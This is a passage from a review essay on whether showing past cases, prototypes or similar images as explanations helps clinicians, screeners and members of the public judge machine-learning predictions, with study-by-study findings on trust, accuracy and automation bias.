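The list of factors was quick to read and fitted the way screeners already worked. They were used to weighing risk factors against protective factors, and asked the researchers to put the two in side-by-side columns. However, some of the list's lead over other explanations may be due to its being the page that opened first, since screeners with a few minutes per case may not have looked much further.

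The list sometimes revealed odd behaviour. One screener noticed that it showed missing birth dates for two parents as a protective factor, and she couldn't imagine why they would protect a child. She probably wouldn't have discovered this if she had instead been shown three similar children with good outcomes.

The third display in the table also used past cases, but summarized them as a group. It showed what share of children with a given score the authorities had later removed from home, and the range of their other characteristics. Screeners said this was too much information for a live decision but could help with training. One participant who trusted the model less wanted to see earlier referrals for the same family.

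### Preferences and decisions

None of these ratings measures whether people made better decisions. Zytek and colleagues could not have measured this because the artificial data had no real outcomes. When they asked participants what had made them trust the model, the most common answer was that the score agreed with their own intuition. People can rate an explanation highly because it confirms what they already think, even when they are wrong.

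Brown and colleagues' study has a similar gap because its participants never saw a false alarm. The model had flagged all five patients as high-risk, and an experienced clinician had checked that they looked high-risk, so more trust was reasonable. A good explanation should also reduce trust when the model raises a false alarm.

In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, Wagner and Schlippe (2026) showed 33 doctors and medical students chest X-rays with AI diagnoses, half of which were false. Although 88% of participants said it was important for AI to explain its diagnosis, 50% trusted false diagnoses across the explanations tested. Their favourite explanation was a box around the affected area with a written report. Even with this explanation, 32% of the participants' own diagnoses were false and another 20% were partly false. The survey shows that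 people can like an explanation that doesn't reliably protect them from the model's errors, though it did not include past cases.

People may not predict their own needs correctly. Ketabi and colleagues surveyed 46 radiologists and trainees, and 42 said they could not trust a model without explanations. Yet most also said an unexplained model could have a place in their work if it consistently performed as well as radiologists.

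People's preferences can also understate how useful past cases are. In the recipe experiment by Kim, Rudin and Shah, people did better with prototypes but didn't clearly prefer them. Similarly, a survey can't show whether the nurses who ranked similar patients last would have caught more or fewer of the model's errors if they had seen such cases.

Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore want researchers to measure results instead of perceptions, and to compare people who receive explanations with people who don't. For example, researchers would give past cases to half of the lead inspectors and count how many hazards each half finds per hundred visits.

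## Experiments with clinicians

Several research groups have given clinicians past cases and measured the effect on their decisions. In the most informative design, clinicians decide under three conditions: alone, with the model's prediction, and with the prediction plus past cases. Comparing the first two conditions measures the effect of the prediction, and comparing the second and third measures the effect of adding the cases.

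Unless an experiment also tests clinicians with the prediction but no explanation, the explanation can get credit for a gain that came from the prediction. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Jin, Fatehi and colleagues in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the model's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a heat map of the regions that influenced it. Of the six-point gain between the first and last conditions, 5.2 points came from the prediction, and the 0.8 points added with the heat map were not statistically significant.

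### Separating right predictions from wrong ones

A clinician shows *appropriate reliance* if she follows the model when it is right and overrides it when it is wrong. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a model's output without enough checking. Researchers have to split the results by whether the model was right to tell the two apart, because the difference may not show in the average.

Suppose doctors assess 100 patients, and the model is right about 80 of them and wrong about 20. The table shows how many patients the doctors get right.

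| | Alone | With the prediction | With the prediction and past cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right (80 patients) | 60 | 68 | 74 |
| Model wrong (20 patients) | 12 | 9 | 6 |
| All 100 patients | 72 | 77 | 80 |

Past cases raise average accuracy from 77% to 80%, so a hospital that saw only the bottom row would probably adopt them. But on the 20 patients the model is wrong about, doctors make 14 errors when they see past cases, 11 when they see only the prediction, and 8 when they work alone. The cases make doctors follow the model more often, whether or not it is right.

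The gain also depends on how accurate the model is. In this example, the cases raise the doctors' accuracy by 7.5 points when the model is right and lower it by 15 points when the model is wrong, so they help on average only if the model is right more than two thirds of the time. At a hospital where the model was right for only 60 patients in 100, the same doctors would get 69 patients right with no help, 69 with the prediction alone, and 67.5 with the prediction and cases.

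Good models make few errors, so researchers usually have to add some to their experiments. If a model is right 98% of the time, a random set of 12 patients will most likely include no wrong predictions. Adding errors lets researchers measure how clinicians respond to them, but the average accuracy in such an experiment no longer predicts accuracy on a ward. The added errors may also make clinicians more suspicious than they would be of a model that had been right for months.

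### Do similar images improve accuracy?

The largest experiment here tested similar images as a substitute for a prediction. Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020), in *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, recruited 302 people from 41 countries, 169 of them board-certified dermatologists. Participants looked at photographs of pigmented skin lesions and chose between seven diagnoses. They diagnosed each lesion first without help and then with one of four kinds of support:

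- the probability that a neural network gave to each of the seven diagnoses
- the network's probability that the lesion was malignant
- similar images with known diagnoses, which the software found by comparing embeddings
- the share of earlier human raters who had chosen each diagnosis.

The network's seven probabilities raised accuracy from 63.6% to 77.0%, but the similar images did not improve it. Participants spent an average of 16.5 seconds when they had similar images and 4.6 seconds when they had the probabilities, and they opened fewer of the similar images as the test went on.

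This is good evidence against that particular display, but weaker evidence against past cases in general. The software always showed the four closest images for each of the seven diagnoses, or 28 in all. If nine of a lesion's ten nearest neighbours were melanomas and one was a harmless mole, the participant still saw four melanomas and four moles. Participants therefore couldn't use the number of images to judge which diagnosis was likely. They had to compare small images, on a website designed for phones and tablets, to work out what they could have read directly from the probabilities. Tschandl and colleagues acknowledge that another form of image retrieval might help. Their experiment also can't show what similar images would add to the probabilities, because nobody saw both.

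*Saliency-Enhanced Content-Based Image Retrieval for Diagnosis Support in Dermatology Consultation* describes a method that uses maps of the important image regions to guide the search, and reports that retrieval accuracy rose from 77% to 84%. But an image with the right diagnosis helps only if the doctor recognises it as the right match.

Past cases should also be compared with predictions, which have continued to help clinicians. *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* tested a newer model, PanDerm, on the same seven diagnoses. Seeing its probabilities raised the accuracy of 41 clinicians from 69% to 80%, and the least skilled gained the most. PanDerm alone was right 81% of the time, so clinicians who used it did no better than the model. To improve on this, past cases would have to help clinicians recognise some of the model's errors without making them doubt too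 many of its correct diagnoses.

### More trust, but no measured gain in accuracy

Similar images may also fail to help because the software's criteria for similarity differ from the doctor's. A pathologist in a study by Cai and colleagues (2019) complained about one retrieved image, "yes it looks like this image, but it's not important". The study, *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms during Medical Decision-Making*, describes SMILY, software that finds images of prostate tissue with known diagnoses and lets pathologists adjust the search. They can crop the new image to the part that matters, mark retrieved images that are good matches, or move a slider to ask for more or less of a feature.

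One slider is for fused glands, which help distinguish grade 3 from grade 4 cancer. To build it, the researchers had pathologists label which images had fused glands, then used a simple classifier to find the direction in the embedding that separates the two groups. Moving the slider shifts the new image's embedding along that direction, and the software retrieves the neighbours of the shifted point. For example, if the embedding is (2, 1) and the direction is (0, 1), a setting of +0.5 shifts the embedding to (2, 1.5). About 20 labelled images were enough to find a direction close to the one found with the full set of labels.

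Twelve pathologists then assessed six prostate images that earlier pathologists had disagreed about. Each used SMILY for three images and a plain list of similar images for the other three. They rated both systems from 1 to 7.

| | SMILY | Plain list |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness of the images for diagnosis | 4.7 | 3.7 |
| Effort required | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| Trust in the system's capability | 6.0 | 4.7 |
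| Trust in its benevolence | 5.8 | 2.6 |
| Would continue using it | 5.6 | 2.7 |

All these differences were statistically significant, and all twelve pathologists preferred SMILY. But the choice of system had no significant effect on accuracy or on the pathologists' confidence in their diagnoses. The experiment was too small to settle whether the systems differ in accuracy. With 36 diagnoses per system and accuracy of around 70%, it could have reliably detected only a difference of roughly 30 percentage points or more. It also had no condition without similar images, so it can't show whether searching for them helps at all.

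Pathologists may have good reasons to trust a search they can adjust. When the software returned a surprising image, they wondered whether the result was a mistake or pointed to something they had missed. Some ran a reasonable test by cropping out a feature they thought had skewed the results and searching again.

Adjusting the search can also create false confidence. Suppose a pathologist suspects grade 4 cancer and marks the grade 4 images as good matches. The software returns more grade 4 images, and she becomes more confident. But she asked for those images, so their number is not independent evidence of grade 4. Cai and colleagues warn about this confirmation bias, though they found no sign that SMILY made decisions worse.

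### Do clinicians catch the model's errors?

Experience doesn't fully protect clinicians from a wrong prediction. In a follow-up with 155 people, Tschandl and colleagues altered some of the network's probabilities so that they favoured a random wrong diagnosis. Unaltered probabilities had improved participants' accuracy by a median of 9.5 points, but the altered ones reduced it by a median of 6.3 points. Participants at every level of experience did worse.

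In the main experiment, experts who were unsure of their first diagnosis gained 13.4 points from seeing the probabilities, while confident experts gained nothing. Tschandl and colleagues suggest that confident experts should ignore the model. The least experienced participants tended to accept a prediction that contradicted their own diagnosis, even when they were confident. The follow-up used only probabilities, so it didn't test whether similar images would have helped anyone notice a wrong prediction.

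*Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs* (Suresh, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) tested past cases as explanations of a model's predictions. Eleven physicians and three medical students classified single heartbeats from electrocardiograms as normal or as one of three kinds of irregular beat. They used three displays in turn, classifying 12 heartbeats with each. The model was wrong about four of the 12.

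The first display gave the prediction and its probability, and highlighted the parts of the heartbeat that mattered most. The second showed the heartbeat's nearest neighbours in the training data, with the number in each class, and let participants overlay the neighbours' traces. Its prediction was the neighbours' majority class, so the past cases were a built-in explanation. The third added an editor that let participants stretch or otherwise change the heartbeat and see how the neighbours changed. The table shows how often participants agreed with the prediction.

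| | Highlighted features | Neighbours | Neighbours and editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right | 64% | 70% | 67% |
| Model wrong | 73% | 48% | 50% |

Participants agreed with wrong predictions more often than with right ones when they saw highlighted features. When they saw neighbours, their agreement was 22 points higher for right predictions than for wrong ones. Appropriate reliance should produce a difference in this direction, but participants still accepted about half of the wrong predictions.

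The recordings suggest why the highlights failed. Seven participants began to give the correct answer, saw the model's wrong prediction and then found reasons to agree with it. One physician started to call a heartbeat abnormal, saw that the model had called it normal, then noticed a couple of normal-looking features and changed her mind. All the participants said they gave the prediction less weight when the neighbours' overlaid traces varied a lot. They could also judge whether the variation made medical sense. For example, a "fusion" beat combines a normal beat with an abnormal one called a ventricular ectopic beat, so one participant thought it reasonable that some of its neighbours were ventricular ectopic.

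The result is promising, but with 14 people judging four wrong predictions, there were only 56 judgements per display. Participants agreed with the model in about 41 of the judgements made with highlights and about 27 of those made with neighbours. A few unusual heartbeats could account for much of that difference. A participant could also disagree with a wrong prediction without making the right diagnosis, and participants often wanted more information before committing themselves. Nobody saw a prediction without an explanation, so the neighbours may have helped or the highlights may have done harm.

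A study of lung scans suggests the opposite. In *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model*, Gallée, Lisson and colleagues (2024) asked six radiologists to rate how likely 36 nodules were to be malignant. The radiologists saw predictions from Proto-Caps, the network that shows a prototype for each attribute of a nodule. For twelve nodules they saw only the prediction, for another twelve they also saw a score for each attribute, and for the last twelve they saw the prediction, the scores and the prototypes. Half of the predictions in each set were wrong.

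When the model was right, the radiologists were most accurate with the full explanation. When it was wrong, the scores alone made little difference, but adding the prototypes made the radiologists less accurate. The constructed table shows the same pattern.

The radiologists were fairly confident in the model's right predictions whether or not they came with an explanation, but their confidence in its wrong predictions tended to increase as the explanation grew. Ud Din and colleagues describe the study as showing that explanations raised confidence in right and wrong predictions alike. The original result is worse, because confidence rose mainly for the wrong predictions.

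This experiment is also very small. Each display had only six wrong predictions, so the six radiologists made 36 judgements of wrong predictions per display. The displays used different nodules, which may have differed in difficulty. The radiologists saw flat images instead of the adjustable three-dimensional scans they normally use, and had no patient history. Gallée and colleagues suggest that this may have made them less confident and easier to influence.

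The results may have been opposite because one display showed conflicting evidence and the other didn't. If Proto-Caps wrongly predicts that a nodule is smooth, it shows the radiologist a smooth nodule and no evidence for a spiky one. The electrocardiogram display showed neighbours from every class among the nearest cases, so participants could see when the evidence was divided. This explanation remains a hypothesis because the two experiments also differed in their tasks, models, outcome measures and comparison conditions.

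Other kinds of explanation haven't reliably protected clinicians from automation bias either. Ud Din and colleagues describe three experiments, none of which tested past cases:

- *Ten clinicians* followed 86% of the predictions in a study by Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues in 2025, even for cases that the researchers had deliberately chosen because the model was wrong. The explanations included feature attributions.
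- *Twenty-eight clinicians* diagnosed breast cancer less accurately as Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak added more detail to the explanations, also in 2025.
- *Ninety-two radiologists* made 2,760 decisions about mammograms for Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues in 2023. Heat maps did not reduce their reliance on wrong suggestions, with or without numerical scores for the image's features.

### Designs that slow readers down

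Some researchers try to prevent automation bias by withholding the model's prediction. Cabitza, Natali and colleagues (2024), in *Never tell me the odds*, showed doctors similar cases for each of two possible diagnoses without saying which one the model predicted. They call this a "pro-hoc" explanation, because it comes before a decision instead of justifying one. They also describe it as an example of "frictional AI", which is software designed to make the user do some of the thinking.

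Ud Din and colleagues report that the accuracy of 16 doctors rose from 78.8% to 80.9%, or about one more correct diagnosis in every 48. The gain was small but statistically significant, and it was clearest for specialists. The doctors achieved it without being given a diagnosis they could copy.

In 2025 Cabitza, Famiglini and colleagues tested a related design in *From oracular to judicial*. They gave ten readers evidence both for and against a diagnosis. Ud Din and colleagues report that the readers were more accurate than with a single prediction, and that their trust better matched whether the advice was right. The arguments need not be past cases, so the experiment is more direct evidence for showing both sides than for showing cases.

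Withholding the prediction often removes the most useful information the software can offer. In the skin lesion experiment, the network's probabilities raised accuracy by 13 points. Hiding the prediction prevents doctors from copying its errors, but also from using it to correct their own. The two experiments used different tasks, so their gains aren't directly comparable, but a hospital with an accurate model would want to test the display without a prediction against the prediction alone before it stopped showing predictions.

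Showing equal numbers of cases for each diagnosis can also mislead. If 98 of the 100 scans most similar to a new one show a fracture, a display with two fractures and two healthy spines makes an easy case look difficult. The skin lesion display had the same fault. Adding the number of similar cases with each diagnosis, or their distances from the new patient, would restore the missing information. But it would also give doctors something close to a verdict again, which brings back some of the risk that they copy it.

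### Are example-based explanations the best kind?

Ud Din and colleagues reviewed 51 studies of explanations for medical images, published up to November 2025, and concluded that example-based methods had the most consistently positive results of any kind of explanation. Eleven of the studies used example-based explanations and 37 used feature attributions such as heat maps.

Most of the studies are weak. The median number of clinicians was ten, and 33 of the 51 studies had ten or fewer. The reviewers rated about 60% of the studies as having a high risk of bias and only eight as having a low risk. (Their counts for the three levels of risk add up to 52, not 51.) Size has a large effect on these ratings, because the reviewers automatically rated any study with fewer than ten clinicians as high risk and any study with 10 to 19 as at least moderate risk.

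The studies also measured opinions and decisions much more often than safety. The table covers all kinds of explanation and counts only studies that measured an outcome explicitly.

| Outcome | Studies | Positive results |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness in clinical work | 22 | 20 |
| Understanding | 33 | 25 |
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 |
| Safety, including resistance to wrong predictions | 6 | 2 |

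Higher trust counts as a positive result here, whether or not the trust was warranted. Both positive results for safety come from the designs by Cabitza and his colleagues.

The strongest evidence for example-based methods in the review by Ud Din and colleagues is a 2022 experiment in which Mertes, Huber and colleagues randomly assigned 118 people to one of three explanations. People who saw counterfactual examples reported more trust and satisfaction than those who saw either of two kinds of feature attribution. But a neural network had generated the counterfactual images, so they weren't past cases and had no real patient or known outcome behind them. The participants weren't clinicians either. The paper's title describes its explanations as being for "medical non-experts". Ud Din and colleagues acknowledge that this limits what the experiment shows about clinical use, but they include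 all 118 people in their total of 861 clinicians.

The other main support comes from the two designs that slow readers down, which had 26 readers in total. The papers share two authors, so independent researchers still need to repeat the results.

The review also attributes one unfavourable result to the wrong kind of explanation. Its list of methods classes the Proto-Caps study as example-based because the network uses prototypes, but its discussion of automation bias presents the study as evidence against feature attributions. The explanation did include attribute scores, but the radiologists' accuracy when the prediction was wrong fell only if they saw prototypes as well. Counting this study with the other example-based ones would make the results of that group less consistent.

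The review omits two experiments on retrieved images, the pathology study by Cai and colleagues and the skin lesion study by Tschandl and colleagues. The skin lesion study had more than twice as many participants as any study in the review and found that similar images did not improve accuracy. Its search covered papers about "explainable" AI, but researchers who work on image retrieval often describe it as decision support. A search for evidence about past cases needs to include both terms.

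The review gives good reasons to doubt that heat maps help clinicians make better decisions, but much weaker reasons to think that past cases do. The term "example-based" covers explanations that use real patients, learned prototypes or artificial images, and a good result for one kind is not evidence for the others.

### Accuracy, trust and appropriate reliance

*Accuracy.* A good prediction makes clinicians more accurate, but these experiments do not establish that past cases add to that benefit. The clearest gain from real cases is about two percentage points, in a small study that withheld the prediction. If every diagnosis were independent, researchers would need about 5,700 diagnoses in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting a gain of that size, from 78.8% to 80.9%. They would need fewer if the same doctors judged the same patients both ways. There could therefore be a small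 benefit that was not detected in most of these experiments.

Clinicians can come to trust a system more when it shows them past cases, especially if they can control the search. This has happened without any measured gain in accuracy, and the radiologists who saw prototypes tended to trust wrong predictions more. A hospital therefore shouldn't treat a rise in trust as evidence that past cases improve clinicians' decisions.

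*Appropriate reliance.* Studies conflict on whether showing past cases helps doctors catch a model's errors. Physicians who saw neighbours from several classes accepted fewer errors than those who saw highlighted features, but radiologists who saw prototypes did worse when the model was wrong than those who saw only the prediction. The most plausible explanation is that doctors accept more errors when they see only cases that support the prediction than when they see cases with mixed outcomes or no cases. Researchers could test this by giving doctors the same model and patients, and randomly assigning each doctor to see only supporting cases, the nearest cases whatever their outcome, or the prediction alone.

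## Experiments with the public on recidivism, loan and insurance decisions

Unlike a doctor who doubts a prediction, a loan applicant who is refused automatically can't override the decision and has to judge whether it was fair and whether to contest it. Researchers have tested how past cases affect such judgements, mostly by asking members of the public to judge decisions about other people.

### Learning about one similar customer

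Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *‘It’s Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage’*, invented people who had each received an adverse decision from an automated system. One of them, Sarah, is 35 and has driven for 17 years. She drives 800 miles a month, a fifth of it at night, and has had one accident, which wasn't her fault. Her insurer tracks her driving and has refused her its cheapest rate. The researchers wrote four styles of explanation for decisions like this.

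| Style | What Sarah learns |
|---|---|
| Past case | Claire, an earlier customer, was 38, had driven for 18 years, drove 850 miles a month, a quarter of it at night, and had an accident in the following year |
| Counterfactual | Sarah would have qualified if she had done at most 10% of her driving at night, or had driven at most 700 miles a month |
| Feature influence | Night driving and mileage raised her predicted risk, while her age and experience lowered it |
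| Group statistics | 31% of drivers in their thirties qualified, as did 26% of people who regularly drive at night |

Claire's case is a weak argument for refusing Sarah. Claire drove more than Sarah and did more of it at night, so Sarah can reply that Claire was the riskier driver. Claire was also slightly older and more experienced, which suggests lower risk. Because the differences are mixed, her case does not support the refusal a fortiori. The explanation leaves out whether Claire had earlier accidents, which rate she paid, and how many similar drivers had no accident.

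Binns and colleagues first interviewed 19 people, who thought aloud as they read 15 cases about loans, promotions, car insurance, overbooked flights and frozen bank accounts. Several objected that one person's outcome doesn't determine another's. One said an earlier employee might have performed poorly for some other reason, so the new candidate wouldn't necessarily do badly. Another pointed out that a past borrower might have stopped repaying because he had become terminally ill.

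This objection applies to any prediction based on other people, and participants raised it against statistics too. The complaint in the paper's title came from someone reacting to a percentage. But a single case makes the objection easier to raise, because the reader can imagine a particular reason why things went wrong for that person. A model trained on thousands of drivers averages over such individual circumstances. Claire's explanation mentioned thousands of similar cases but gave details only of hers.

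The researchers then ran two online experiments, in which people rated on five-point scales whether the process was fair, whether it considered appropriate factors and whether the person deserved the outcome. The first had 325 participants in five groups of 65. Four groups each saw a different style of explanation throughout, and the fifth saw none. The style made little difference, with significant effects only on ratings of the factors and, for loans, of the process. The reported tests compare the four styles with each other, so they don't show whether any explanation was better than none.

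In the second experiment, 65 people considered someone whom four lenders or insurers had turned down, each of which explained its decision in a different style. This time past cases did worst. When participants saw past cases, they consistently thought the process less fair and the factors less appropriate than when they saw a counterfactual. For loans, they also thought the outcome less deserved. Past cases sometimes scored lower than the other two styles as well.

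Binns and colleagues suggest that people who see the same style of explanation repeatedly get used to it and pay more attention to the facts about the applicant. The first experiment may be closer to ordinary life, since most people get one explanation for one refusal. But people who have never seen a counterfactual may not notice what a past case leaves out. A lender that showed only past cases could therefore get few complaints about them, even if other explanations would be more useful to applicants.

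The interviews suggest one reason for the difference. A participant approved of a loan refusal because the explanation showed that the applicant could get the loan with another £2,000 of income or by borrowing less. Claire's case contains no such advice. Understanding a decision was also only moderately correlated with thinking it was deserved (0.36), whereas ratings of fairness and deservedness were closely correlated (0.69).

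These results come from invented explanations of different lengths, not explanations of a real model's predictions. The participants had nothing to lose and could not ask for a human review. Someone who had lost money because of Claire might be much more critical, or might look harder for a way to use her case.

### How matching cases can expose a borderline prediction

Binns and colleagues had no model, so they couldn't test whether people noticed real unfairness. In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) could test this because they built a fairer and a less fair version of one model. Both versions used logistic regression to predict whether defendants in the COMPAS data from Broward County would reoffend. The features were race (the researchers included only black and white defendants), age, prior convictions, juvenile convictions and the seriousness of the charge. The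 researchers trained one version on the raw data, and it gave black defendants a higher predicted risk than white defendants with the same record. They trained the other on data they had processed to reduce this bias. Both versions were about 67% accurate.

To explain a prediction with past cases, the software looked for people in the training data with identical features and reported how many had the predicted outcome. It often found matches, because the features allow only 200 combinations and the training data covered 4,222 people. In the paper's example, the model predicts that Iliana, a young black defendant with a juvenile record and no other convictions, will reoffend. Ten people in the training data had the same features, and six of them reoffended.

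A share close to half suggests that the prediction was borderline. Logistic regression adds up the contributions of its features on a scale called log-odds, and in the raw-data model being black added 0.177. A black defendant with a predicted 52% chance of reoffending would have had about a 48% chance if he were white with the same record, changing the prediction to "not likely to reoffend". A black defendant at 60% would have dropped to about 56%, leaving the prediction the same. Race could therefore change the prediction only for people near the boundary. Dodge and colleagues found 23 defendants for whom it did, and the model's confidence in those predictions never exceeded 54%.

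If the model's probabilities are roughly right, about half of the people identical to these defendants will have reoffended. A reader who sees that only 52% of them did can tell that the prediction might easily have gone the other way. With few matches, though, the share is unreliable. Iliana was one of the people whose prediction had changed because of race, yet 60% of her matches reoffended. Even if the true rate were 52%, a group of ten would include six or more reoffenders about 43% of the time.

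The share also can't show that race was the reason for the prediction, since everyone who matched Iliana was also black. According to the counterfactual explanation, the model would have made the opposite prediction if she were white. Past cases could show this too if the software displayed white defendants with the same record next to her, along with the model's predictions for them. Those defendants would be real counterfactual examples, but the experiment didn't include such a display.

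The researchers recruited 160 American online workers. Each saw one style of explanation, from one version of the model, for six defendants. Race had changed the raw-data model's prediction for two of the six. Participants made their own prediction, saw the model's prediction and the explanation, and then rated from 1 to 7 how fairly the software had made its prediction.

Participants rated the processed-data model as fairer, and rated predictions about the defendants affected by race as much less fair than the others. The table compares the styles. Most of these results fall just short of the usual threshold for significance, a p-value below 0.05.

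| Style | Overall fairness rating | Gap between affected and other defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Past cases | Lowest | Larger than with feature influence (p = 0.07) |
| Counterfactual | No clear difference from past cases | Larger than with feature influence (p = 0.02) or group statistics (p = 0.07) |
| Feature influence | Higher than past cases (p = 0.06) | Smaller than with past cases or counterfactuals |
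| Group statistics | Higher than past cases (p = 0.08) | Smaller than with counterfactuals |

Counterfactuals were best at revealing that race had changed a particular prediction, especially with the raw-data model. Past cases may have helped too, but the evidence is weaker. The paper reports no clear difference between the explanation styles in how well they exposed the model's overall bias.

A low fairness rating is useful only if the prediction deserves it. Some participants who saw past cases distrusted the method as well as the prediction. One complained that the software had compared a defendant with only 22 identical people, of whom little more than half had reoffended. The nearly even split was a good reason for doubt, but the complaint about the small number was partly a misunderstanding, because the model had learned from all 4,222 people in the training data. The mistake was easy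 to make because the display was worded as if the prediction came from comparing the defendant with those 22. Another participant asked, "is anyone really identical if more things considered".

Support was often weak, and for 24% of the test data, between 45% and 55% of the identical people had the predicted outcome. Dodge, the paper's lead author, later argued against explaining with cases, partly because such explanations can refute themselves. But a model that is wrong for a third of defendants should have many predictions that look doubtful.

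Participants' conclusions also depended on their views about using race to predict crime. About a third considered it fair, or neither fair nor unfair, and they did not rate the raw-data model as less fair than the other model. An explanation can therefore show that race changed a prediction without leading the reader to object.

### What makes a past case convincing

Evidence against a prediction also lowered ratings in an experiment in *Cases are King* (Gates, Leake and Wilkerson, 2023). The software predicted whether people leaving a pub were over the legal alcohol limit for driving from the most similar of 85 real drinkers, so the past case was a built-in explanation. The 89 participants each saw predictions for the same 12 drinkers. The researchers had chosen some drinkers with close matches and some without. About half of the predictions were wrong, but the researchers did not tell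 participants which.

The similarity of the past case significantly affected how convincing participants found the explanation and how far they would trust the software in future. It did not significantly affect whether they thought the explanation gave good information about the software's decision. More similar cases seem to be more convincing, though the researchers say they can't say this definitively. Wrong predictions also seem to have lowered all three ratings, which would mean that participants had some sense of when the software was wrong.

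Some explanations added a counterexample, the most similar drinker on the other side of the limit. Adding it lowered ratings of convincingness and trust by about 0.3 points out of five, compared with showing the nearest case alone. Gates and colleagues had expected the counterexample to help people judge how far the nearest case applied, but they describe its effect as detrimental.

That conclusion depends on whether more trust is better. If half of the predictions are wrong, people who see only a supporting case probably trust the software too much, and a counterexample that makes them hesitate may be useful. To find out, researchers would have to test whether counterexamples lower trust more for wrong predictions than for right ones. The analysis adjusted for errors but did not report this comparison.

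A 2006 study by Doyle, Cunningham and Walsh, which Gates and colleagues describe, gives some support to this view. Counterexamples had little effect overall but were useful when people thought the software's recommendation was wrong. The study also tested cases chosen to lie closer to the decision boundary, as a fortiori cases do. People preferred these to the nearest cases when deciding whether to admit children with bronchiolitis to hospital, but not for the alcohol limit task or a third task. The a fortiori argument may be worth its extra complexity only when the decision is complicated.

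In 2003, Cunningham, Doyle and Loughrey found that people considered a past case much more convincing than a rule as an explanation for predictions about the alcohol limit. The result supports the old claim that people readily accept arguments from cases, but drinking is a familiar subject. In the 2023 experiment, 90% of participants also had a background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics.

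### Do past cases help people predict reoffending?

*Are Explanations Helpful?* (Wang and Yin, 2021) measured decisions as well as opinions. In its main recidivism experiment, 782 people each made 32 predictions about whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. They predicted alone, saw the model's prediction, and then gave a final answer. Depending on their group, they were also shown one of four explanations or none: nearest neighbours, a counterfactual, each feature's overall importance to the model, or each feature's contribution to the particular prediction.

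Wang and Yin wanted to know whether each explanation helped people understand the model, recognise when it was uncertain, and calibrate their trust in it (much the same as appropriate reliance). Comparing a person's first and final answers shows whether they switched to the model's prediction when it was right and kept their own when the model was wrong.

On reoffending, which most people felt they knew something about, feature contributions met more of the three criteria than the other explanations did. Counterfactuals, which are supposed to be close to the way people explain decisions, did not seem to improve calibration. On a second task, predicting which trees grow in an area of forest, many of the explanations met none of the criteria. The abstract of *Are Explanations Helpful?* does not single out nearest neighbours as a success or a failure on either task. In 2022, Wang and Yin extended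 the work in *Effects of Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* and found that feature contributions still did better on familiar tasks when the model was more complex.

Explanations can also make people trust a model too much. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) lists Wang and Yin's experiment among several that suggest people rely more on a model's wrong predictions when they are given explanations.

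*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2021) compared people working alone, with a prediction, and with a prediction and an explanation. Predictions tended to make people more accurate, but the paper found no conclusive evidence that explanations helped further. People could to some extent tell right predictions from wrong ones, and explanations did not significantly change this ability. *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (2021) notes that people with AI assistance seldom do better than the AI alone, and includes reoffending among its examples. People would therefore usually do at least as well by accepting every prediction.

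Past cases helped more when people had to decide which mushrooms were safe to pick. *Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking* compared nearest-neighbour images with a heat map and an explanation based on visual concepts. The nearest-neighbour images improved decisions the most overall, although the effects varied between mushrooms. All three explanations seemed particularly effective when they gave people a reason to doubt the model.

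The contrast with reoffending may come more from the tasks than from the explanations. Mushrooms that look alike in every important respect are usually the same species, so a good match is strong evidence. But defendants with identical records often have different outcomes, as the even splits in the experiment by Dodge and colleagues showed. If the recorded features barely predict reoffending, even a carefully chosen past case is little help in judging a particular defendant. Images also let people notice details for themselves, whereas a five-feature record leaves them little to compare.

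### From volunteers to professionals

Judges and benefit officers work under different conditions from the participants in these experiments. A judge knows more about a defendant than five features, must give reasons, and may see the consequences of a mistake. Child welfare screeners in the Sibyl project rejected similar cases partly because their profession discourages decisions based on resemblance to earlier families, an objection that might never occur to an online volunteer. These experiments therefore cannot show whether past cases would help such professionals make fairer or more accurate decisions.

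Fraud review is a better setting for testing explanations. Analysts check suspicious transactions every day, and the company often learns later which were fraudulent, so researchers can compare the analysts' decisions with real outcomes. They can also measure how long each review took. But analysts are hard to recruit. AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice* (2023) describes a study of explanation methods that took working fraud analysts away from their normal duties.

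Such studies don't necessarily include past cases. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), which argues that explanations rarely help people and AI together do better than either alone, lists a 2021 fraud experiment by Jesus and colleagues under feature importance. The list doesn't mention the analysts seeing past cases. They may have seen some, since the list describes Wang and Yin's experiment the same way even though one group in it saw nearest neighbours. Still, a good or bad result for feature importance is little evidence of how analysts would use a past transaction that looked fraudulent but was genuine.

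A fair test of past cases in fraud review would need the same three conditions as the most informative experiments with clinicians, including one in which analysts see only the transaction data. Each group would need enough time to read the screen, and researchers would have to report how many transactions it reviewed, because a gain in accuracy might not be worth a much longer queue.

Researchers can screen out some harmful explanations before testing them with professionals. AIhub describes a trial of software to help conference organisers match submitted papers with suitable reviewers. The researchers used a simplified task and stand-in participants. Most people who saw highlighted text as an explanation thought it was helpful, but people shown these explanations made significantly worse decisions. Researchers could test explanations that use past cases in the same way before an agency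 tried them on benefit claims.

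## Use in practice, and the limits of stored records

Most of the evidence on explanations that use past cases comes from experiments, not from systems in daily use. Of the 51 imaging studies that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed, four tested explanations in prospective clinical use, and none of them used past cases. The closest thing to a field test of past cases is a system that works from patient records, a kind of software the review doesn't cover.

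### A bronchiolitis system in an emergency department

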